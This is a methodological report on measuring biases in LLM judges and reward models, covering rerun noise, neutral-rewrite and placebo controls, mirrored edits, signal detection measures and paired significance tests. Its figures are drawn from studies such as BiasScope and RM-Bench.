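On SummEval, reversing the scale accounts for most of Gemma-4-31B's score changes but only a small part of gpt-5.4's. Gemma-4-31B changed 19 percent of its scores under the reversal and hardly any in the plain repeat, while gpt-5.4 changed 18 percent under the reversal and 14 percent in the repeat. The two judges look equally robust if only the reversal is measured. Gemma-4-31B is the second most robust of the seven judges by A_flip and the sixth by the deficit.

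On JudgeBench, a tester who skipped the repeat would have reported that reversing the scale changed 27 percent of gpt-5.4's scores. The plain repeat also changed 27 percent, so rerun noise accounts for all of the disagreement. However, the sample was probably only about 60 items, because the published JudgeBench figures for gpt-5.4 are all multiples of 1/60. With so few items, the test could easily miss a true deficit of several points.

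The altered condition can also be noisier than the original. When Kim and colleagues ran the reversed scale twice with GPT-4o-mini on part of SummEval, the two runs agreed on 86.6 percent of the scores, compared with 90.2 percent on the normal scale. Using the average of these two rates as the baseline lowered the deficit from 25.2 to 23.4 points. The correction is small here, but it is a reason to repeat the altered run of a bias test as well.

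Testers don't need to subtract rerun noise from the gap between two error rates. The noise adds errors as often as it removes them, so it makes the gap more uncertain but doesn't change its expected size. Testers do have to remove the noise before interpreting an agreement rate, because it always lowers that rate.

### Some pairs are much less stable than others

The average share of changed verdicts can hide large differences between pairs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judge 29 pairs of answers, 50 times each, at a temperature of 1. A pair's flip rate is the share of trials whose verdict differs from the most common verdict on that pair. The mean was 13.6 percent, but the medians were 4 and 6 percent. For each judge, eight of the 29 pairs had flip rates above 20 percent, and the highest was 56 percent.

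In ten more trials per pair at temperature zero, the mean flip rate fell to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. The flip rate differs from d, the probability that two runs disagree. If a share m of trials differs from the most common verdict and there are no ties, two runs disagree with probability 2m(1 − m), which lies between m and 2m. For GPT-4.1-mini, d would be between about 8 and 15 percent, so rerun noise alone would give a gap measured on 620 pairs a standard deviation of 1.1 to 1.5 points.

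These figures are probably higher than an ordinary validation set would give. The study deliberately used pairs close in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. It also randomized the answer order in each trial, so its flip rates combine rerun noise with position effects. A perfectly repeatable judge that always picked the first answer shown would therefore have a flip rate near 50 percent. Such a position bias may explain why one pair still had a flip rate of 50 percent at temperature zero.

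Repeating every comparison to correct for this disagreement takes a lot of computation. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found that, at a temperature of 1, a single verdict matched the majority of all 50 trials 86.6 percent of the time, and that reaching 95 percent took 11 verdicts per pair. For the 15 least stable pairs, even 50 were too few. Eleven verdicts on each of 620 pairs take about as much computation as one verdict on each of 6,820. Testers who can find more pairs should use them instead of repeating comparisons, because new pairs reduce both data noise and prediction noise.

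When a study collects several verdicts per pair, averaging them is better than taking the majority, unless the judge will also decide by majority in use. A majority vote can change the expected error rate, which averaging leaves unchanged. In an example from Wang, a model with a 60 percent chance of answering each question correctly approaches 100 percent accuracy under majority voting.

### A repeatable judge can still react to irrelevant edits

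A low d shows only that the judge is stable when its input stays the same. On MT-Bench, Gemma-4-31B repeated its score in 95.6 percent of cases, the highest self-agreement of the seven judges. After the scale reversal, 62.3 percent of its scores matched, and its deficit of 0.333 was the largest in the experiment.

A judge with no rerun noise may still have many verdicts that are close to a tie. With software that fixes the order of additions, the same token wins every time on the same input, but its margin may be so small that a harmless change of wording could reverse the verdict. Testers would then measure a d of zero and still see verdicts flip after an edit, even if the judge doesn't have the suspected bias.

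*The Coin Flip Judge?* provides some evidence of such sensitivity. Its author reworded the judging instructions without changing their meaning and ran 20 trials with each version on ten pairs. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and pair. Some of these changes may be due to chance in borderline cases, but 20 trials average out much of the rerun noise. To measure this kind of instability, testers have to change the wording of the answers without adding the suspected feature.

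## Check that the edit changed only the intended feature

A rewriting model that adds a feature to a wrong answer may also correct the mistake, lengthen the answer or improve the prose. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) noticed that GPT-4o corrected nearly all the typos in the texts it rewrote, although they had told it to change only one attribute. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that LLM reviewers gave research papers higher scores after an LLM had polished them.

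Some instructions ask for several changes at once. To test for authority bias, *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) has a model add invented citations and academic jargon to the wrong answer and make the correct answer worse, for example more casual or hedged. If the judge then errs more often, the cause could be the citations, the jargon or the damage to the correct answer.

Testers can separate such features by changing them one at a time. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a cautious version of 504 conference papers. All six LLM reviewers tended to score the confident version higher. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 40 percent of the papers and the cautious version higher for 6 percent. But the versions differed in both boosters, such as "clearly", and hedges, such as "may". In a follow-up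 with three of the reviewers, adding hedges to the confident versions lowered all three reviewers' scores. Removing boosters had a smaller effect, which was significant only for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The higher scores for the confident versions were therefore largely due to their having fewer hedges.

### Did the edit correct the wrong answer?

If the edit turns the rejected answer into a correct one, a judge that picks it has made no mistake. Lai and colleagues looked for such cases by having another model, GPT-OSS-120B, compare the two answers in each pair. It classed 40 of 610 original pairs (6.6 percent) and 157 of 1,838 pairs from three edited sets (8.5 percent) as equivalent. The rate for the original pairs should be zero, because every JudgeBench pair contains one correct and one incorrect answer. Either the checker or some of the labels must be wrong, so the rise of just under 2 points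 is more informative than either percentage.

A corrected answer adds an error only if the judge picked the chosen answer in that pair before the edit. Corrections in 2 percent of pairs can therefore raise the error rate by at most 2 points. Lai and colleagues argue that this is far less than the rise they observed in any judge. That is true of the average rises, which range from 4.5 to 10.8 points, but not of every accepted bias. For Qwen3-8B, the error rate rose by 10.1 points for "elaboration bias", and most of that rise must have another cause. It rose by only 0.4 points for "moral licensing" and 0.8 for "stereotype bias", and corrected answers alone could explain either rise.

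The 2-point estimate is uncertain. Its 95 percent interval would run from about −0.4 to 4.3 points if all the checked pairs were independent. The three edited sets are also a small sample of the accepted biases, and some features probably lead to more corrections than others.

Corrected answers are probably more common among the pairs a judge gets wrong. To build JudgeBench-Pro, Lai and colleagues collected 1,341 edited pairs on which Qwen3-32B erred in both orders. Human annotators found that the two answers agreed in 163 of these pairs, or 12 percent.

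Testers should check every edited answer, not just a sample. A program can compare final answers for mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and rerun the tests for code. If an edit has made a wrong answer correct, testers should drop the pair from both the original and edited sets before calculating the gap.

### What truncation says about length

Lai and colleagues cut the edited answers back to about their original length to find out whether longer answers explained the rise. They ran this check on RewardBench because they feared that truncating JudgeBench answers would affect the verdicts too much. They compared edits for a mixture of biases with edits for length bias alone. The table gives error rates in percent and average lengths in tokens.

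| Rejected answers | LLaMA-3.1-8B error rate | Length | Mistral-7B error rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.9 | 183 | 34.7 | 210 |
| Length edit | 58.5 | 375 | 65.7 | 426 |
| Length edit, truncated | 24.6 | 175 | 29.9 | 199 |
| Bias edits | 46.4 | 241 | 54.7 | 276 |
| Bias edits, truncated | 27.9 | 170 | 36.1 | 196 |

Before truncation, the bias edits raised the error rate by 21.5 points for LLaMA-3.1-8B and 20.0 for Mistral-7B. After truncation, they raised it by 3.0 and 1.4 points, so truncation removed about 86 and 93 percent of the increase. Lai and colleagues conclude that added length is not the key to the increase, but one could just as well conclude that length caused most of it.

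Neither conclusion is safe, because truncation removes content along with length. An answer cut off in the middle may lose its conclusion or the passage that contained the suspected feature. *BabelJudge* (2026) instead uses truncation to test whether judges notice missing information. After truncation, the length edit left Mistral-7B with an error rate 4.8 points below the original, which shows that losing content can affect the result.

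Comparing the two truncated sets partly controls for this damage. The bias edits then lead by 3.3 points for LLaMA-3.1-8B and 6.2 for Mistral-7B, which suggests that they did more than add length. However, truncation removed about 53 percent of the length-edited text but only 29 percent of the bias-edited text, so it probably damaged the length-edited answers more.

It is better to control length while writing the edit. The bias edits made answers over 30 percent longer, although the instructions asked the teacher to preserve length unless the bias was about length. Testers can measure each rewrite and ask for another if it is too long. To test length by itself, they don't need a rewriting model. *BabelJudge* lengthens an answer by repeating some of its sentences at the end, which adds no information or polish.

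### Would a weaker teacher create more false biases?

Lai and colleagues also considered whether the teacher model might introduce biases of its own. If so, they reasoned, a less capable teacher should introduce more spurious ones, but the smaller teacher yielded fewer accepted biases. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, whose original error rate was 41.7 percent, they found 19 accepted biases with GPT-OSS-120B as the teacher, with an average error rate of 53.8 percent. With the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, they found 9, with an average of 47.7 percent. For Qwen2.5-7B, they found 19 with the larger teacher and 17 with the smaller one.

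The argument works only for side effects of incompetence, such as garbled text. A stronger teacher writes clearer and more persuasive prose, so it would also produce the larger rise if judges were simply responding to better writing. The same would be true if they were responding to corrected answers, since a stronger teacher is more likely to notice a mistake.

The number of accepted biases is also hard to interpret because the teacher both proposes the candidates and writes the edits, and a teacher that proposes more candidates will usually have more accepted. Giving both teachers the same list of candidates would make the comparison fairer, but testers would still need to know how much each teacher's rewriting raises the error rate when it adds no suspected feature.

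### Subtract the effect of a neutral rewrite

BiasScope has no such control. To add one, testers have the same teacher rewrite every rejected answer without the suspected feature, and show the results to the judge with the same chosen answers in the same order. If D_n is the set with neutral rewrites and D_b the set with the bias edit, then

corrected gap = Err(D_b) − Err(D_n).

In an invented example, a judge's error rate is 37 percent on the original pairs, 42 percent after a neutral rewrite and 44 percent after the bias edit. The bias edit raises the error rate by 7 points, but rewriting alone accounts for 5 of them, so the corrected gap is 2 points. The judge may still have a bias towards polished prose, but testers should report it once, not under every candidate bias they test.

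The control has to be neutral only about the suspected feature. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) studied general rewriting with prompts that range from "Rephrase the following text" to requests for more clarity, fluency or polish. A plain request to rephrase would be too mild for BiasScope, because its prompt includes instructions to be clear and persuasive whatever the bias. The best control is the same prompt without the description of the bias. The neutral rewrites should also match the bias edits in length, unless length is the feature under test.

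The same neutral set can serve as the control for every candidate bias, so it adds only 620 rewrites and 620 verdicts per judge. Several neutral sets would be better, because two rewrites of the same answer always differ slightly. If five neutral sets gave error rates between 40 and 44 percent, a 44 percent error rate after a bias edit would be within the range that neutral rewriting produces.

The size of the rewriting effect is hard to predict. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also had the reviewers score the original papers. Only two of the six reviewers scored the confident rewrites significantly higher than the originals, so a rewrite by a strong model doesn't always raise the score. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) relied on human ratings, which showed no measurable change in quality after its LLM rewrites. Those ratings are useful evidence about quality, but a judge can react to differences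 that people overlook.

Testers can avoid the problem when they can attach the feature to an answer. Four of the seven edits in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, including one for prestige, use a fixed template and leave the body of the answer unchanged.

### Rewrite twice to cancel side effects

Reber and colleagues developed another control for reward models, which give each answer a numerical score. They first have an LLM rewrite an answer to add or remove an attribute, and then have it rewrite the result to reverse the change. They compare the two rewrites with each other and leave the original out. For an answer y that lacks the attribute, with R for the reward,

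effect = R(y with the attribute added) − R(the same text with the attribute removed again).

Both texts have now been through the rewriting model, so a side effect that occurs in both directions cancels out.

They tested the method on an attribute that should have no effect, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that start with one. One of these reviews had a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also corrected the typos, which raised the reward to −5.6. Comparing these two scores suggests that an initial vowel lowers the reward by 2 points. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to restore the vowel, the typos stayed corrected and the reward stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gave an estimated effect of zero. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as the number of typos increased,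 while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

The method assumes that the side effects are the same whether the model adds or removes the attribute, and that they contribute to the reward separately from it. The second assumption is doubtful for an error rate, because if polish alone already makes the judge pick the wrong answer in a pair, the suspected feature can't add another error there. Neutral rewrites have the same limitation.

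In a BiasScope test, the double-rewritten gap would be the error rate with the feature added minus the error rate with it removed again. Each candidate needs its own second rewrite, so testing the 48 accepted biases of Qwen2.5-1.5B would take 29,760 more texts. It therefore makes sense to screen candidates with a shared neutral set and double-rewrite only the few that matter most. Testers should check the final answer after both rewrites, since the teacher could correct it in either one.

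In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) applied double rewriting to LLM judges as well as reward models. They tested five features, including length, jargon and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), on 100 questions each. They also took the majority of three human judgments for every pair. The three LLM judges preferred the more sycophantic answer about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people. The human baseline is especially useful when no answer is objectively correct.

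### A one-sided shift without the suspected feature

Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *When Noise Fabricates Bias* that meaningless changes to a text can push a judge's verdicts almost entirely in one direction. Testers therefore can't recognize a real bias by its direction alone, even though an unsteady judge might be expected to change its verdicts both ways.

Ryu and colleagues studied judges that look for social bias in a text. In one item, two employees are working a double shift, one of them is exhausted by noon, and the question is who lacked the stamina. The judge reads a model's response and decides whether it supports the first person, the second or neither. Ryu and colleagues treat "neither" as a neutral verdict and the other two as biased.

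They collected 3,822 such responses and added five kinds of surface noise:

- typos
- informal spelling and fillers
- missing punctuation and capitals
- informal spelling with particles from other varieties of English, such as "lah"
- a combination of the first three

The rules never add, remove or reorder content words, but no human readers checked that the meaning stayed the same. The table shows the results at the intensity that Ryu and colleagues consider closest to real user text. The last column was calculated for this report.

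| Judge | Verdicts changed, by kind of noise (percent) | Neutral to biased, typos | Biased to neutral, typos | Observed ratio | Ratio expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.3–12.3 | 240 | 2 | 120 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.5–6.3 | 112 | 20 | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.7–1.8 | 31 | 9 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7–2.1 | 30 | 24 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

These judges had three options, so a judge that guessed would give a biased verdict two times in three, not 50 percent of the time. If noise made a judge replace some of its verdicts with such guesses, more would change from neutral to biased than from biased to neutral. The last column gives the ratio expected from guessing, based on each judge's verdicts on the clean text. Ryu and colleagues test against equal numbers in both directions, which is too strict because guessing alone would make the numbers unequal. Compared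 with the ratio expected from guessing, Gemma-4-12B's result is unremarkable, but Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B still show a strong shift.

Neither rerun noise nor the choice of typos is likely to explain a ratio of 120 to 1. With each of four random seeds for the combined noise, Llama-3.1-8B changed between 253 and 288 verdicts from neutral to biased and at most four in the other direction. Ryu and colleagues suggest that the judge has to take in the whole response to reach a neutral verdict, while a fragment left intact by the noise can be enough for a biased one.

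The noise had added no prejudice to the texts, but a tester who saw only the verdicts might conclude that writers who make typos are more prejudiced. Similarly, a large excess of harmful over helpful flips after a BiasScope edit shows that the edit had a systematic effect, but not that the named feature caused it. A mirrored edit, which adds the feature to the chosen answer instead, helps to separate preference from confusion, but testers still need a neutral control.

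### Use placebo labels when the edit is in the prompt

Some tests leave both answers unchanged and edit the prompt around them, for instance by naming a well-known model as the author of one answer. A placebo label, which looks similar but contains no relevant information, then serves the same purpose as a neutral rewrite.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five judges choose between two summaries of near-equal quality. Two people compared 100 such pairs, and one called 94 of them ties and the other 92. The judges saw the summaries without labels, with placebo labels, and with labels that attributed the first summary to an LLM and the second to an older summarization method. The table shows what percentage of the time each judge picked the first summary when it had to choose one.

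| Judge | No labels | Source labels | Placebo labels | Source minus placebo (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 54 | 100 | 96 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47 | 86 | 68 | 18 |
| Mistral-7B | 55 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46 | 75 | 23 | 52 |
| Zephyr-7B | 51 | 100 | 92 | 8 |

Gemma-2-9B showed a 46-point preference for summaries labelled as the work of an LLM, but placebo labels produced a 42-point shift, so the stated source accounts for at most 4 of those 46 points. Even those 4 points are uncertain, because the true number of comparisons may have been 100. Tapwal and colleagues report results out of 1,000, but every count in these three conditions is a multiple of ten.

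For Qwen2.5-7B, the placebo labels moved the verdicts towards the second summary, so the corrected effect is larger than the uncorrected one. A label meant to be empty can evidently have a strong effect of its own. Testers should try several placebos and swap them between the two answers.

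## Tell a preference from confusion

An edit can also make a judge more likely to guess. For example, a judge that notices a mistake in a short answer may miss it in a longer one, even if it has no preference for long answers. A neutral rewrite can't rule this out, because the suspected feature may itself hide the mistake.

### How guessing alone produces a gap

Suppose a judge knows the better answer on a share k of the pairs and flips a fair coin on the rest. Half of its guesses are wrong, so

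error rate = (1 − k) ÷ 2.

If k is 0.27, the error rate is 36.5 percent, which is close to Qwen3-8B's rate on the unedited JudgeBench pairs. If an edit lowers k to 0.12, the error rate rises to 44 percent. BiasScope's rule would accept the candidate bias because of this 7.5-point rise, even though the judge in this example has no preference.

If an edit turns a share m of the known pairs into guesses, an error rate of e percent rises by m(50 − e) points. Confusion can therefore raise the error rate to 50 percent but no higher, and the rise can be largest where the judge originally made few errors.

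Guessing affects measures that count only harmful flips even more. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* uses a "Bias Sensitivity Rate", the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the edit. Under the guessing model, a judge with a 36.7 percent error rate that tosses a new coin for every guess would score 29 percent on this measure even if the edit had no effect.

### Do BiasScope's results look like guessing?

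None of the overall error rates on edited pairs in BiasScope's main table is clearly above 50 percent, the rate expected from guessing. Before the edits, all seven judges made the fewest errors in mathematics, which also shows the largest average rise. Lai and colleagues conclude that bias affects a judge more easily when the task is simple, but confusion would produce the same pattern because mathematics started furthest below 50 percent.

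The other subjects help distinguish a preference from confusion. The table shows BiasScope's error rates in percent, averaged over the seven judges. The last column shows how much the error rate would rise if the edits made every judge guess.

| Subject | Original pairs | Edited pairs | Rise (points) | Rise if all verdicts became guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 32.0 | 43.1 | 11.1 | 18.0 |
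| Reasoning | 43.4 | 48.9 | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| General knowledge | 44.8 | 50.9 | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| Coding | 47.5 | 54.3 | 6.8 | 2.5 |

Confusion could account for the whole rise in mathematics and reasoning, but not in general knowledge or coding. Coding had the least room for confusion and still shows the second-largest rise. A preference fits the four subjects more evenly. To produce these rises, the added feature would have to decide the verdict on 16 percent of pairs in mathematics, 13 percent in coding, 11 percent in general knowledge and 10 percent in reasoning. So the mathematics result is compatible with confusion but is poor evidence for it. Qwen3-8B doesn't fit the pattern, since its error rate rose by only 2.5 points in mathematics but by 10.7 in reasoning, where it had less room.

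Some error rates also rose well above 50 percent. LLaMA-3.1-8B's error rate on coding rose from 52.4 percent to 61.5 with BiasScope's usual teacher, 64.9 with GPT-OSS-120B and 67.8 with GPT-OSS-20B. The last two are above the range expected from guessing on 73 pairs. With GPT-OSS-120B as the teacher, Qwen2.5-7B's error rate on all 620 pairs rose from 43.4 to 56.5 percent. The length edits on RewardBench raised two judges' error rates to 58.5 and 65.7 percent. In these cases the judges preferred something about the edited answers, though it may have been better prose rather than the named feature.

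GPT-4o's error rate of 74.7 percent on JudgeBench-Pro is harder to interpret. The rate is too high to come from guessing, but Qwen3-32B had already misjudged every pair in that set, and GPT-4o may make some of the same mistakes about the questions themselves.

An error rate below 50 percent doesn't rule out a preference either. Qwen3-8B's 14 accepted biases gave error rates between 37.1 and 46.8 percent, and a preference or confusion could produce any of them.

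### Add the feature to the chosen answer too

Testers can tell a preference from confusion by adding the feature to the correct answer instead of the wrong one. A judge that prefers the feature will then make fewer errors than on the original pairs. If the feature only makes the answers harder to compare, the judge will make more errors whichever answer has it.

Let E₀ be the error rate on the original pairs, E_r the rate with the feature added to the rejected answer, and E_c the rate with it added to the chosen answer. Then

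direction = (E_r − E_c) ÷ 2

lost discrimination = (E_r + E_c) ÷ 2 − E₀

The two add up to the gap that BiasScope measures, E_r − E₀. BiasScope's length edit, for example, raised Qwen3-8B's error rate from 36.7 to 43.5 percent, a gap of 6.8 points. Lai and colleagues ran no mirrored edits, so the values of E_c below are invented.

| Case | E_r (percent) | E_c (percent) | Direction (points) | Lost discrimination (points) |
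|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 43.5 | 29.9 | 6.8 | 0 |
| Confusion only | 43.5 | 43.5 | 0 | 6.8 |
| Equal parts of both | 43.5 | 36.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

A negative direction means that the judge dislikes the feature.

The mirrored edit needs its own checks. A rewriting model can damage a correct answer or repair a wrong one, and the judge's verdicts on damaged answers would look like confusion. If the judge favors polished prose in general, that would look like a preference for the feature, so testers should also make neutral rewrites of the chosen answers and subtract the directional shift in verdicts that those rewrites produce.

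Mirroring is easiest when the feature is a label. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, told six judges that one answer dated from 1950 and the other from 2025, and then swapped the dates. They measured how much more often a judge picked the first answer when it had the newer date. Confusion alone would leave this difference at zero on average, because it favors neither date. On 100 pairs of creative texts, the difference was 71 points for Claude 3 Haiku, 16 for GPT-4o and 9 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. This design shows the direction of a preference without correctness labels, but it can't measure how much worse a judge becomes at telling good answers from bad ones.

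Testers can't replace this experiment by reading the judge's explanations. Claude 3 Haiku never mentioned the dates in its reasons.

### A mirrored test on real data

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for reward models that contains both kinds of edit. Each correct and each incorrect answer comes in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per question. The correct answer has the richer style in three of them, the styles match in three, and the incorrect answer has the richer style in three. In the last group, even a leading reward model at the time was right in only 46.6 percent of comparisons.

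In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) report all three accuracies for a reward model they trained from Gemma 2 9B. It was right 87.6 percent of the time when style favored the correct answer, 70.6 percent when the styles matched, and 42.4 percent when style favored the incorrect answer. The error rates are 12.4, 29.4 and 57.6 percent. With the matched pairs as the baseline, the error rate rises 28.2 points when style favors the incorrect answer. Direction accounts for 22.6 of those points and lost discrimination for 5.6, so most of the rise comes from a preference for richer style.

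They then retrained the model on reweighted data to reduce this preference. The direction fell to 8.5 points, but overall accuracy hardly changed, from 66.9 to 66.4 percent. A preference can therefore have almost no effect on an overall score when it helps on as many pairs as it hurts.

### Why a pure preference can look like confusion

The linear split is only approximate. When the reward model's error rate is 29.4 percent, a preference can remove at most 29.4 points of error by favoring correct answers, but it can add up to 70.6 by favoring incorrect ones. A strong preference therefore tends to raise the average of E_r and E_c, and this rise appears in the split as lost discrimination. For example, if a feature decides the verdict on 20 percent of pairs and the original error rate is 36.7 percent, the split gives a direction of 10 points and lost discrimination of 2.7 points, even though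 the feature has not made any answer harder to assess.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception and judgment, offers a better scale. It separates sensitivity, the ability to tell two kinds of thing apart, from response bias, a general tendency to give one response. *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments* illustrates this with people judging sentences. Someone reluctant to call any sentence unacceptable has a "yes" bias, however well they can tell good sentences from bad.

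For a judge, a hit is picking the answer with the added feature when that answer is correct, which happens at a rate of 1 − E_c. A false alarm is picking it when it is wrong, at a rate of E_r. The standard formulas, given for example in *Neural excitability and sensory input determine intensity perception with opposing directions*, then become

d′ = z(1 − E_c) − z(E_r)

c = −½ × [z(1 − E_c) + z(E_r)]

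where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. The sensitivity d′ is zero for a judge that can't tell right from wrong, and the bias c is negative for a judge that leans towards the feature. Analysts often divide d′ by √2 when there are two options to choose from, but this doesn't affect comparisons between edits.

On Qwen3-8B's original pairs, d′ is 0.68. In the invented preference case above, d′ is almost unchanged at 0.69 and c is −0.18. In the confusion case, d′ falls to 0.33 and c is zero. The same reasoning applies to people who must say which of two time intervals contained a signal. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)* explains that, at equal sensitivity, someone who favors one interval scores higher when the signal is in that interval than when it is in the other.

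Most of the reward model's apparent confusion disappears on this scale. Its d′ across the two mismatched groups corresponds to an error rate of 31.5 percent if the model had no style preference. That is 2.1 points above the rate for matched styles, compared with an increase of 5.6 points under the linear split.

*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the same distortion with position preferences. It estimates how strongly each judge responds to differences in quality. If the estimate doesn't account for position, a judge that favors the first slot seems less sensitive than it is, even when testers average over both orders. For answers of nearly equal quality, the estimate shrinks by a factor of about 1 − D², where D is the rate at which the judge picks the first of two equally good answers minus the rate at which it picks the second. A judge that picks the first answer 90 percent of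 the time has a D of 0.8, so its estimated sensitivity is about 36 percent of the true value. For the judge Llama-4-Scout, accounting for position raised the estimate from 0.36 to 0.67. Averaging over mirrored edits hides a feature preference in much the same way.

Signal detection theory has limits too. The formula for d′ assumes that the judge's impressions of correct and incorrect answers follow normal distributions with equal spread. A single change can also affect both bias and sensitivity. In 168,000 trials with three language models, *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) found that raising the temperature shifted the models' response bias and increased their sensitivity. If a judge favors a feature in some pairs and disfavors it in others, the two preferences can cancel out in the direction and appear as lost sensitivity on either scale. Testers who suspect this can calculate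 the direction separately for each subject.

### Self-preference or difficult questions?

Testers can't make a mirrored edit for every suspected bias. Judges may favor their own answers, for instance, but a tester can't turn an existing answer into one the judge wrote without changing its text. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) uses a different control.

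Earlier studies took questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior, and measured how often it still voted for that answer over a better one from a reference model. These questions tend to be hard for the judge, so it may be guessing. Roytburg and colleagues therefore keep the question and the reference answer but replace the judge's answer with another model's answer that also lost to the reference. They subtract the judge's average probability of voting for the other model's answer from its average probability of voting for its own, with each probability averaged over both answer orders.

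They reran four earlier studies in this way, with 16 models and nine datasets. Three results show how much the control can matter:

| Judge and dataset | Vote for own inferior answer (percent) | Vote for another model's (percent) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 30.0 | 36.5 | −6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU (exam questions) | 35.5 | 35.2 | 0.3 |
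| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0 | 42.7 | 19.3 |

Qwen2.5-7B was less likely to vote for its own wrong answers than for those of other models, so the original 30.0 percent is not evidence of self-preference. Qwen2.5-72B did favor its own wrong answers, but by much less than 62 points.

Of the 54 combinations of judge and dataset in the main results, 28 still showed significant self-preference at the 5 percent level. Roytburg and colleagues also give an overall figure of 89.6 percent, but describe it inconsistently. In the abstract, it appears to be the share of self-preference that remains significant, while in the introduction it is the share that the judge's uncertainty explains. The introduction must be right, because they conclude that only 10.4 percent exceeds the control, and the relative reductions in the 54 results average 93.5 percent.

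That share is large partly because the original measure was weak. A judge that guessed on every hard question would vote for its own wrong answer half the time, and so would score 50 percent self-preference on that measure.

The control also depends on which answers replace the judge's own. One wrong answer may be more persuasive than another, and a judge may vote for its own because it still believes the same mistake. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only replacements with the same wrong final answer as the judge's. Averaged over three datasets, Qwen2.5-72B's self-preference fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points, but Llama-3.3-70B's rose from 4.4 to 13.5. They consider the results consistent overall, but the estimates for individual judges clearly depend on which replacements are used.

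Evidence that newer judges favor their own output is mixed. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each select 20 story elements from a list of 200 and then score all the selections on a seven-point scale. The task removes differences in writing style. After adjustment for selection quality and judge strictness, models scored their own selections 0.18 points higher than other models' selections. Excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores reduced the difference to 0.003. But judges scored a selection about 0.4 points higher when the prompt called it their own than when the prompt attributed it to another model, regardless of which model had made it.

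*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found self-preference without any labels. Eight recent models answered 620 questions from doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges ranked it.

Guessing can't explain that result. A judge that ranked at random would put its own answer in position 4.5 on average, which would look like self-preference in a model with weak answers and the opposite in a model with strong ones. These effects would cancel across the eight judges, but all eight favored their own answers. The judges may favor their own style, or they may repeat the medical judgments that shaped their answers. To tell which, testers would need answers from other models that reflect the same medical judgments in a different style.

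## Test the gap on paired verdicts

Neutral rewrites and mirrored edits help explain a gap, but testers also need to know how likely chance is to produce a gap that large. The judge gives one verdict on each pair before the edit and one after it, and each verdict is right or wrong, so every pair falls into one of four cells. The table uses the invented example of 100 pairs, where the error rate rose from 30 to 37 percent.

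| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before the edit | 58 | 12 (harmful flips) | 70 |
| Wrong before the edit | 5 (helpful flips) | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 63 | 37 | 100 |

The 25 pairs that the judge gets wrong both times add the same amount to both error rates, so they cancel out in the gap. With b harmful flips and c helpful flips among n pairs,

gap = (b − c) ÷ n,

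which here is 7 percentage points. The 83 unchanged verdicts contain no information about the direction of the effect. They affect only its size, since the same 17 flips among 620 pairs would make a gap of 1.1 points.

### Treat each flip as a coin toss

If the edit has no systematic effect, each flip is as likely to be harmful as helpful, and the number of harmful flips behaves like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. The exact McNemar test, a form of the sign test, uses this fact. Its p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction, if the edit has no systematic effect:

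p = 2 × [C(m, k) + C(m, k + 1) + … + C(m, m)] ÷ 2^m

Here m is b + c, k is the larger of b and c, and C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k flips out of m. If b and c are equal, p is 1.

Ten flips can fall in 1,024 equally likely ways. At least nine flips are harmful in 11 of these, so a split of 9 against 1 gives a two-sided p of 22/1,024, or 0.02. For 8 against 2, p is 112/1,024, or 0.11. Changing the direction of a single flip therefore moves p across the usual 0.05 threshold.

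With fewer than six flips, the two-sided exact test cannot give a p-value below 0.05. Five harmful flips and no helpful ones give 2/32, or 0.063, while six give 2/64, or 0.031. Testers who decide in advance to look only for rises can halve these values, but they can't report a bias against the feature as a finding.

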